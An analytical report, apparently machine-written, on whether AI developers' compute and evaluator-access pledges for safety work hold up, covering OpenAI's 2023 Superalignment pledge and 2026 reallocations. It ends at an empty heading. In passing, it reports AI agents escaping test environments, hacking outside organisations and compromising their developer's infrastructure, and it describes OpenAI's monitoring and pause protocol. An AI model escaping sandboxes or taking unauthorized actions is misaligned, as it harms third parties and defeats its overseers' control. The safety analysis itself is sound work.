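# Would pledged compute and evaluator access be there when joint AI safety work needs them?

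## What a pledge of compute or access promises, and how it can fail

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Engineers count it in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or the arithmetic operations a job takes. The developers of the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have promised some of their compute to safety work, meaning research and testing that aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. In an early example, OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute in 2023. Developers have also promised to give outside evaluators access. These are organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety practices, and they can do little unless the developer opens its models, staff or internal systems to them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to take in embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside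 the company.

Some of these promises take effect at once. Others are standby pledges, which are promises to hold a resource ready and release it to others when a stated need arises. The request that obliges the pledger to deliver is the call. Governments and grid operators have long experience with standby pledges for troops, vaccines, aircraft and power plants. These pledges all have much the same problem, which is that the pledger makes the promise when conditions are calm but has to deliver when they are bad and it may want the resource for itself.

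### What competes for the chips

An AI developer divides the same stock of compute among four uses. Training produces new models, first through pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large amount of text and other data, and then through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is scored on them. Research uses smaller experimental runs to work out what to train next. Inference runs finished models to answer customers' requests, which brings in the revenue. Safety work uses compute to test models, monitor them in use and study how they work internally. A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time. Any rival use for a pledged resource is a competing claim, and the pledger's own claims are usually the strongest.

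Giving an evaluator access to a model takes resources, though it seems easier than giving compute because the company keeps the model. The evaluator's tests run on chips, the developer's engineers have to answer questions and set up accounts, and a thorough test before release can delay a product. Access also puts trade secrets at risk.

People are as scarce as chips. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described moving some of them to safety work. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had over several months transferred dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was transferring more than 100 others. It had also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January 2027. Those three teams train the company's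 models and serve its customers, so the transfers set back both model development and revenue. Anthropic accepted this on its own timetable and for its own safety work. A standby pledge is a larger commitment, because someone else decides when the resource is needed and someone else receives it.

Amodei also announced a trial that comes closer to a reservation, because it sets aside time for security and safety research and excludes the most tempting competing use. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that raises the top level of capability, its researchers will not use that model to help make the next generation more capable. Security and safety researchers may use it during those days if Anthropic finds it safe to use internally.

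### The joint efforts of late 2026

Three developments in the autumn of 2026 brought competing developers into some form of joint safety work. The most formal is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that each company is to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. President Trump called the pact "morally binding". It contains no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*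 reports that the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

Two months later, on 3 December, the companies agreed to dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to hold the board committee's first review of compliance by that January date. Deadlines make it possible to tell whether a company has kept its word, which the September text hardly did. But these deadlines apply to what each company does internally, and give no other party a right to use its chips.

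OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also cooperating directly, alongside the Accord. In mid-September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said this cooperation had been active for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). Competitors who coordinate can violate antitrust law. Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver, but Lehane thought the three companies could work together without one, according to Business Today. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Kitson reports that a Senate proposal for a narrow exemption would cover sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. The proposal as Kitson describes it does not cover pooling compute, which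 is much harder to share than data.

The same three companies want to set up a standing body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on one with its rivals, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the body is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves, and that the companies had first wanted federal oversight for it. By 4 December no report had appeared that the body exists, and the plan is known mainly from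 unnamed sources.

Its planned functions still bear on pledges. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, accrediting auditors, and deciding how companies should carry out their existing voluntary safety commitments. That last function could make loose promises possible to check. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself. Some members doubted that the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has the resources for the testing frontier models now need, and wanted to add further evaluations. Someone would have to supply the extra compute and access for these.

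The joint efforts include promises of testing and audit but no pooled reserve of compute that several parties could draw on in an emergency, so one would have to be built from scratch. Neither the Accord's four measures nor the planned authority's list of functions includes one. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, made commitments in the "Paris call" of November 2026. They agreed to permit some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong, but the reported commitments do not include a reserve. Google and Meta did not sign. The newest joint text with company backing, the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III presented on 4 December, is more general still. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology*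 (2026) notes that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

### Four ways a pledge fails

A pledge can fail because the company announces a number but never sets aside a budget, cluster or team to meet it. Idle chips cost money every hour, so a company that doesn't expect anyone to claim the chips it pledged has good reason to let its training teams use them, and not to warn those teams that they might lose them. Outsiders may not notice for years, because they can't tell whether the resource was reserved until someone asks for it.

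A pledge can also fail when the resource exists but the pledger refuses to hand it over. Open refusals are rare, so it makes more sense to look for indirect ones, such as a dispute over whether the stated need has arisen or a legal review that does not end. Vague wording makes these refusals easier. If a pledge applies "in an emergency" but does not specify who can declare one, the pledger in effect decides whether the pledge has been triggered.

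Lateness is harder to see in the record, because the pledger can truthfully report that it delivered. Suppose a developer promises 1,000 chips for a 30-day emergency and sends 600 after ten days. The outsiders get 600 chips for 20 days, or 12,000 of the 30,000 chip-days pledged. The delivery rate, the share of the pledge that arrived in usable form and in time, is 40 percent. If the emergency had lasted only a week, the rate would have been zero. Access can also arrive too late. An evaluator who receives a model the day before its release can still write a report, but the report cannot change the decision to release.

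The last way a pledge can fail is that what arrives is in a form the recipient cannot use. Older chips may lack the memory for a large model. Compute credits, which a company gives in place of cash to cover a set value of cloud computing or model use, are useless in a week when the cloud has no free chips. Security rules can unintentionally have the same effect. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require that its most sensitive models train and run only on clusters with tightly restricted access. An outside team that had borrowed ordinary chips could not use them to study one of those models. Evaluators face the same problem if they get access to a model without the records that explain its behaviour, or receive a report from which the developer has cut the important finding.

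### The release decision

Once a call comes, the pledger has to choose whether to deliver, delay, shrink or refuse. This is the release decision, and a short inequality describes it. The pledger delivers if

V < P + F + R + B

Here V is the value to the pledger of its own best use of the resource during the period. P is the payment it receives for delivering. F is the expected penalty for refusing, which is the size of the penalty times the chance that anyone imposes it. R is the damage that refusing would do to its reputation. B is the shared benefit at stake for the pledger, which is its share of the gain that the joint effort would lose if it didn't deliver.

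V is large for an AI developer, and competition makes it larger. A month's delay in a training run does more harm when a rival may release first. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists domestic and global competition, the profit motive and Trump's opposition as obstacles to any coordinated slowing of AI development. It also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large stock market flotations, though OpenAI had postponed its own. Investors in such a company look closely at any compute it gives away.

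On the other side of the inequality, P and F are currently close to zero for most AI pledges. The Accord offers no payment for compliance and sets no penalty for breach. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay on slowing down there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Amodei now believes that voluntary promises will not reach everyone, and he wrote in the sequel that the "only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

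That leaves reputation and shared benefit as nearly the only reasons to keep a pledge. Amodei thinks reputation can be a strong one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take a sudden interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suspects some of the evidence, because a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to name the practice whether or not it mattered. A company's reputation also suffers only from failures that people can see, so concern for it may make a company keep a promise with a date and a number on it, but is much less likely to make it maintain a reserve that nobody can inspect.

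As in other collective efforts, a company that pledges chips and then keeps them still benefits, like everyone else, if the others make the world safer. If five companies pledge and three would be enough, each can hope that the others will deliver.

The inequality also explains why failures are so often partial, since it applies to each chip separately and V varies between chips. A pledger under pressure will first release what it values least, which tends to be older hardware and off-peak hours. It can then report a delivery and get most of the reputational benefit, while giving up only a small part of the value that full delivery would require.

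### When every pledger needs its chips at once

An invented case shows how much depends on timing. Five developers each pledge 1,000 chips to a common effort that needs 3,000. Each delivers its full 1,000 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. If they act independently, the effort gets its chips whenever at least three of the five deliver. With p for the probability that any one developer delivers, the sums are these:

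| Developers that deliver | Formula | p = 0.80 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 3 | 10 × p³ × (1 − p)² | 0.2048 | 0.0214 | 0.1811 |
| exactly 4 | 5 × p⁴ × (1 − p) | 0.4096 | 0.2036 | 0.0488 |
| all 5 | p⁵ | 0.3277 | 0.7738 | 0.0053 |
| at least 3 | sum of the above | 0.9421 | 0.9988 | 0.2352 |

At p = 0.8 the chance of 3,000 chips is 94 percent. A planner might reasonably be content with that.

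Now let a crisis occur with probability 0.25. In a crisis each developer wants its chips for itself and delivers with probability 0.35; at other times it delivers with probability 0.95. The average has not moved, since 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.95 = 0.80. The chance of 3,000 chips has:

0.25 × 0.2352 + 0.75 × 0.9988 = 0.81

The effort succeeds 81 percent of the time overall, but 24 percent of the time in a crisis. If the effort exists to deal with crises, 24 percent is the relevant figure. The expected delivery in a crisis is 1,750 of the 5,000 pledged chips.

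This is correlated demand. The event that triggers the call also raises the pledgers' own need for chips, so V in the inequality rises for all of them in the same week. Bringing the chance of receiving 3,000 chips in a crisis back to about 94 percent would take fifteen developers on the same terms, or three times the nominal reserve. A planner who has seen only calls in quiet times will have recorded a delivery rate near 95 percent, and so would expect too much in a crisis. Grid operators partly address this problem by derating, which means counting a power plant at less than its nominal size according to how much they expect from it under stress. Derated in the same way, each pledge here is worth 350 chips.

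It is less certain than the example assumes that AI developers would all be short at once. There is some evidence that they would be. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents had broken out of test environments, according to Fladgate, and OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. A company investigating such incidents needs its safety staff and much of its compute for itself. But a crisis can also free compute. When Anthropic postponed its pretraining run by at least six weeks, the value of the most demanding competing claim on its compute fell for that period, and other developers might also postpone runs after a bad enough scare. V would be much lower for a call that arrived during such a pause, but the call would still depend on the developer's goodwill, since the Accord gives no outsider a claim on the idle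 capacity.

Much the same questions apply to a pledge of chips, evaluator access or troops. What did the pledger promise, in what units and by what date? Who decides when the pledge is due, and can the pledger dispute that decision? What else does the pledger need the resource for, and would the same emergency increase that need? What financial, legal or reputational consequences does the pledger face if it fails to deliver? How much of what it pledged did it deliver on time and in usable form?

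## OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute, 2023 to 2024

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research team, Superalignment. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend, and the team had four years to work out how to do this for systems much smarter than humans. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. The plan depended far more on compute than on staff. In *24*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023), Leike said the team had about 20 people and was unlikely to pass 100 within the four years. He said its strategy was to "turn compute into alignment", and OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute for that reason.

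### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI makes the promise twice in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). At the top of the post, the company announces the team and says that it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it adds a period and a purpose, promising "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment".

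The promise covered 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023. Leike told Filan that this meant everything OpenAI had access to at that moment plus everything it had ordered. Including orders made the promise larger at first than it sounds. If half of the secured chips had still been on order, for example, 20 percent of the total would have equalled 40 percent of the chips then running. But the promise excluded any chips OpenAI ordered later. Filan asked whether the company would keep the same proportion as it acquired more compute, and Leike said it depended, because the team might need much less than 20 percent, or it might need more and "have to go back and ask".

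Many people missed that the pledge covered only compute OpenAI had secured to date. At the launch, the South China Morning Post left out "to date" and reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20 percent of the compute "it has secured over the next four years", which a reader could easily take to include future purchases. Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, introduced an interview with Leike by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20 percent of its computational resources, without mentioning a date. During the interview, he raised a listener's point that the pledged amount might end up small beside OpenAI's future compute. Leike thought this was the wrong comparison. He preferred to compare the pledge with what OpenAI had devoted to alignment before, and said it was an increase of much more than three times.

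OpenAI gave a period of four years but no schedule. One person familiar with the team's work said that the company never told the team how to calculate the amount (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Fortune). The promise could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or even 1 or 2 percent for three years and nearly all of the rest in the fourth.

It was also unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI promised it to "this effort" in a sentence that had just introduced a new team, so the phrase most naturally means that team's work. But OpenAI also wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute", and called Superalignment only its chief bet in basic research. OpenAI did not say who would check the amount, and it did not promise to publish a record of it.

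### The same 20 percent, counted four ways

An invented example shows how much the missing schedule matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute in 2023, where a unit is the work that one percent of that stock can do in a year, and that its fleet of chips triples every year. The percentages below are shares of the whole fleet in each year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Units over four years |
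|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| 20 units in all, spread evenly | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20 units in all, mostly in year 4 (1, 1, 1, 17) | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 20 units every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 20% of the fleet as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The largest total is forty times the smallest. OpenAI's wording rules out the last row, although that is probably how most people understood the promise. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI meant 20 units or 80. A company that thinks of its compute as chips would give the safety researchers a fifth of them for four years, which comes to 80 units. If it thinks of compute as a budget of chip-hours, it would set aside a fifth of that budget and use it over four years, which comes to 20.

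Tripling is a realistic rate. In a later essay on its business, OpenAI measured its compute by the electric power it draws and reported 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025. The research group Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025. But newer chips do more work for the same power, so Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. At that rate, the fleet would be 6,400 units in year four, and an even share of 5 units would be less than 0.1 percent of it.

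When compute grows this fast, a company can fulfill a fixed pledge more easily by waiting. A company that pledged 20 units in total could provide nothing for three years and then deliver all 20 with less than three days' use of its year-four fleet. The researchers would have had no compute for three of the four years they were given to solve the problem. Leike did expect the heaviest use to come late, once there was an automated researcher to run, so some delay would have suited his plan. But the team needed chips from the start for the experiments it had to do before it could build that system.

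### What the team received

The team, which had about 25 members, lasted about ten months. Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike announced his resignation on 17 May. OpenAI told the remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work.

Four days later Kahn published the most detailed account of what had happened to the compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI had never set the 20 percent aside. The team got its chips through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and its share was far less than 20 percent. Between budget meetings, OpenAI researchers could ask for extra capacity, called "flex" compute, but Kahn's sources said senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and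 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. The team still published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

This account comes from anonymous sources, and OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not answer Kahn's requests for comment. The sources had reason to stay anonymous even if their account was true. Some feared for their jobs and some for their vested equity, since OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back that equity if they criticised the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. While those agreements were in force, the silence of other former employees was weak evidence that the team had been treated well. People close to the team could also know about the refusals at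 first hand, and the sources agreed about them.

Leike, speaking under his own name, wrote in posts quoted by CNN (2024) that in recent months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He was leaving after a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, so he was hardly neutral. He gave no figures and did not accuse the company of breaking its promise, but he had run the team and knew its work. In July 2023 he had told Filan he was optimistic that the team could get more than its 20 percent if it had a good use for it. If Kahn's sources are right, within a year OpenAI was refusing the team chips while its compute was still far below 20 percent.

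The only published estimate of the team's share came nearly two years later, in an April 2026 New Yorker article. According to Tech Brew's summary, the article reported that the team had received about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. The magazine drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes Dario Amodei took while at OpenAI. Amodei's notes can hardly be the basis for the figure, because he left years before the team existed. Tech Brew does not attribute the figure to anyone or give the months it covers.

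Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise. In the example, splitting the 20 units evenly over four years gives the researchers 5 percent of the fleet in the first year. The estimated 1 to 2 percent is well below that, but it is consistent with providing most of the compute in year four. The team also existed for less than a quarter of the four-year period, so any reading that adds up to 20 units is compatible with the team never getting close to 20 percent of the 2023 stock. There is much stronger evidence that the researchers asked for chips they could use and managers refused them.

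The detail about old hardware suggests that even 1 to 2 percent may overstate the company's contribution. The newest models were the most relevant to the team's research, and older chips may not have been able to run them.

Leike told Filan that the team did not yet know how to use a fifth of the company's compute, and that he did not want to squander it. A low share in the first months could therefore have reflected a modest need, which counts in OpenAI's favour. That would explain why the team did not request more compute, but not why managers turned down requests it did make.

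A record of how OpenAI allocated its compute would resolve most of the uncertainty about this promise, but the company has never published one. Its figures for safety compute in 2026 cover a later period.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In July 2024 five members of the US Senate (2024) wrote to Altman, asking first whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. If so, they asked what steps it had taken or would take, and if not, what percentage it was giving. Their letter left out the promise's qualifier "secured to date", which made the promise sound larger than it was.

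Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He described the 20 percent as a share of the resources OpenAI "had secured", and maintained that the company had always intended it for safety efforts across the company, not just for one team. He gave no figure for what OpenAI had spent so far. The next day Altman posted much the same message, which NDTV reproduced, but he wrote of "at least 20% of the computing resources" and left out the reference to what the company had secured by 2023. Taken literally, his version matches the last row of the table, which is forty times as large as the smallest reading of the original promise.

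OpenAI is right that it did not reserve the compute for a single team. The 2023 post mentions contributions from many teams, and long before there was any dispute, Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". He gave the example of a method that the Superalignment team would develop and another team would scale up, using much of the compute.

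OpenAI's original wording tied the promise to a specific problem, the alignment of superintelligence, so it does not support the wider claim that the promise covered AI safety in general. In the same post, OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to" its existing work on the safety of current models like ChatGPT, and on other risks such as misuse and bias. When Wiblin asked what would happen to the older safety work, Leike said it would continue as part of the ChatGPT product, while his team dealt with "alignment problems that we don't really have yet".

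The difference affects what OpenAI may count toward its promise. Suppose the company promised 20 units of compute, then spent 15 on filters and tests for its current products and 5 on aligning future systems. If the promise was for safety in general, OpenAI has delivered all 20 units. If it was for superintelligence alignment, OpenAI has delivered only 5, and the other 15 went to work that a company with a commercial product would largely have had to do anyway.

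By the time of the letter, OpenAI was also moving away from the kind of research it had promised to fund. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described their approach to safety. Kahn understood it to put much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make more powerful future models safe. In 2026, according to Tech Brew, Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or a comparable disaster, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing." These remarks do not formally withdraw the four-year pledge, which ends in July 2027, so on the narrowest reading OpenAI still has time to keep it.

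### A claimant inside the company

The Superalignment team was better placed to get the compute it was promised than most groups with such a pledge will be. One of its leaders was a cofounder who sat on OpenAI's board when the company made the pledge, its members worked beside the people who allocated the chips, and OpenAI had published the pledge on its website. But the team had no way to make managers deliver. A flex request was in effect a request for the pledged compute, and the executives who decided on it were also responsible for the research and products that competed for the same chips. They faced no penalty for refusing. Their refusals became public only after the team was gone, so the damage to OpenAI's reputation came too late to help the researchers.

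Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Altman. Altman returned after most of the staff rebelled, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. The sources thought he had been the only person on the team with enough influence to secure its compute. Another source said that the shortage had existed from the beginning. The five sources' account suggests that the company's promise depended on Sutskever's standing with its leaders, while the other account suggests that even he, at the height of his influence, could not get the team what it had been promised.

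Outsiders who rely on a similar promise would know less than insiders about whether it was being kept. They would not see the quarterly budget and could not check a developer's claim that no chips were free. They would also have no colleagues at the developer who could tell them, or a journalist, what had happened.

An outside body, though, could have the advantage of a signed contract. The researchers had only a blog post by their employer, and the strongest response open to Leike was to resign and explain why. So the case is good evidence against relying on goodwill or inside influence, but it doesn't show much about how a developer would treat a contractual claim with a penalty attached. Even a contract would need better terms than the 2023 post. If OpenAI had promised, say, 2,000 chips of the type it used for its newest models, for every hour of every quarter until July 2027, the team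 could have checked at the end of the first quarter whether it had received them.

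## How much compute Anthropic and OpenAI gave to safety work in 2026

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of the compute its safety work used. OpenAI has never published such an estimate for its 2023 promise. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety took about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. The figure is not a pledge of future compute. In the following months Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training and moved resources to safety and security. They described many of these moves in weeks or numbers of staff, so the amount of compute involved is hard to determine.

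### Anthropic's 6 percent

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) notes that the estimate relies on best-effort labels from a single week. Anthropic does not normally sort its compute this way. In its IPO prospectus, which Gan quotes, the company says it plans compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload" (a workload is any job that runs on the chips). A single week's figure can also mislead. If safety uses 6 out of 100 units of compute and a new training run adds 50 units, the safety share drops from 6 to 4 percent, even though safety researchers have the same chips as before.

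The number also depends on what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. If 6 percent of research compute went to pure safety work and another 6 percent to work that does both, a company could honestly report either 6 or 12 percent.

The week probably shows Anthropic's normal allocation, because it came before the company's own summer crisis. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked three organisations. The staff reassignments came after that announcement.

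Six percent of research compute is a smaller share of all compute, since Anthropic also runs its models for customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses the prospectus to break down the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026:

| Use | Billion dollars | Share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | at most 2.38 | 27% |
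| Free access to Claude, Anthropic's model | at most 0.64 | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | at least 5.93 | 66% |
| Total | 8.95 | 100% |

If safety work accounted for 6 percent of the third row, it accounted for about 4 percent of the total, or roughly $360 million in six months. This conversion is rough because it applies one week's share to half a year, treats a share of chip-hours as a share of dollars, and counts all internal use of Claude as research. It also leaves out safety work that Anthropic does while serving customers, such as running filters that check requests for misuse.

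EconoTimes also reports that AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent of Anthropic's research compute in the same week, twice the share that went to safety work. The two shares could overlap, since AI agents can also do safety research.

### What Anthropic did and what it promised

At the start of September, Anthropic reported its first round of changes, which it had already made. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) says the company had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the pauses affected some training environments and gave the company time to set up real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the closed-off systems where it tests models. Around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and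 privacy teams. Pretraining researchers took on safeguard and security work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria, which are a better safeguard than a fixed number of weeks because a team can't meet them just by waiting.

The second round is the six-week delay and the transfer of more than 100 people that Amodei announced on 30 November. By then, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and the transfer, which includes senior technical leaders, was under way. The January start and the 14-day rule for new models were still promises.

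Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If so, the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices than the summer pauses, which came just after the company learned that its own models had broken into other organisations. But the number of staff transferred doesn't show how Anthropic used the chips freed by postponing the run. It could have used them for safety research, for customers, or for smaller capability experiments.

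### OpenAI's shift, and the cost of monitoring

OpenAI's researchers kept making heavy use of the company's chips while some of its training was paused. On 20 July the company found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the container service it used for training. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes OpenAI's own chart of what followed and concludes that the compute "moved rather than stopped". In August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025.

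Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that month, in remarks that thezvi reproduces, that it was a good time to slow down and that "we've shifted a lot of compute". By then OpenAI had paused training of its Astra model for two weeks and was holding back a larger run. These steps show that OpenAI gave up some capability work for a time, but not what share of its compute went to safety.

The figure for monitoring is firmer. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* gives the compute cost as 20 percent and reports that OpenAI is absorbing it instead of charging customers. OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a set capability level use tools. Since August, it has also required monitoring for all use of Astra with tools. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary,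 it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

That 20 percent is not comparable with Anthropic's 6 percent. If it means 20 percent of the compute used by the monitored work, and that work takes, for example, 30 percent of OpenAI's compute, then monitoring uses 6 percent of the company's total. Monitoring is also more likely to keep its compute than safety research is. An OpenAI team that wants to train a powerful model with tools has to run the monitor too, so the compute for monitoring grows automatically with the work that competes with it for chips. No such requirement protected the Superalignment team's compute, and managers could turn down its requests without delaying other work.

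But monitoring mostly protects the models OpenAI is already building and does not replace research on future ones. The Next Web also cites an Axios report that several senior alignment staff had left the company. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but said how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

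The table separates what the two companies had done by early December 2026 from what they had still to do.

| Company | Step | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summer pause of some training | several weeks | done |
| Anthropic | Product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | about 150 people | done |
| Anthropic | Technical staff to safety and security | dozens, then over 100 more | first group done, second under way |
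| Anthropic | Later start for next pretraining run | at least six weeks | under way, start due in January |
| Anthropic | Wait before using new top models for capability research | 14 days | promised |
| OpenAI | Pause in training Astra | two weeks | done |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of models that use tools | 20% compute cost | running |

### What the same chips could earn

Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times the figure a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In its prospectus, quoted by Tom's Hardware, Anthropic describes "a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute".

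We can roughly estimate V, the value of the chips to the company, from these accounts. Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and took in $16.29 billion, or $6.84 for each dollar spent. One percent of its compute bill was $89 million, so at that rate, moving that much compute from customers to safety for six months would have cost it about $610 million in revenue. The last customers a company serves may pay less than the average, so the true loss might be smaller, but with customers waiting it would not be close to zero.

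Research may be worth even more to Anthropic. Gan points out that the company calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" and keeps compute for research when it could sell it to customers, which suggests that it values that compute more than the revenue it would bring. Another possible explanation is that some chips bought for training may not suit customers' requests. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi draws a similar conclusion from the prospectus. He takes it to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this, and that it will not slow down on its own. The six-week delay a month later is some evidence against the last point.

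Anthropic describes the harm from that delay partly as a loss of its lead. Amodei called such setbacks "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mathur reports Amodei's reasoning that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A company with a three-month lead over its nearest rival would lose half of it in a six-week delay.

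Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its IPO on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. Its market value reached $2 trillion on the first day, then settled at around $1.3 trillion. Buyers had some warning of delays. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that the October prospectus disclosed an earlier delay in training a powerful model over security concerns.

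Anthropic has also signed for far more compute than it now uses. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, and that about 80 percent of this is payable or can't be cancelled even if the capacity goes unused. Revenue must grow very quickly to cover this. Growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose to $16.8 billion from $11.6 billion in the second, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). If demand falls short, Anthropic could have idle chips that it has already paid for. Lending them to safety work would cost it little, but if it were short of cash it would probably try to rent them out first.

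### Gan's model: who should give up the compute

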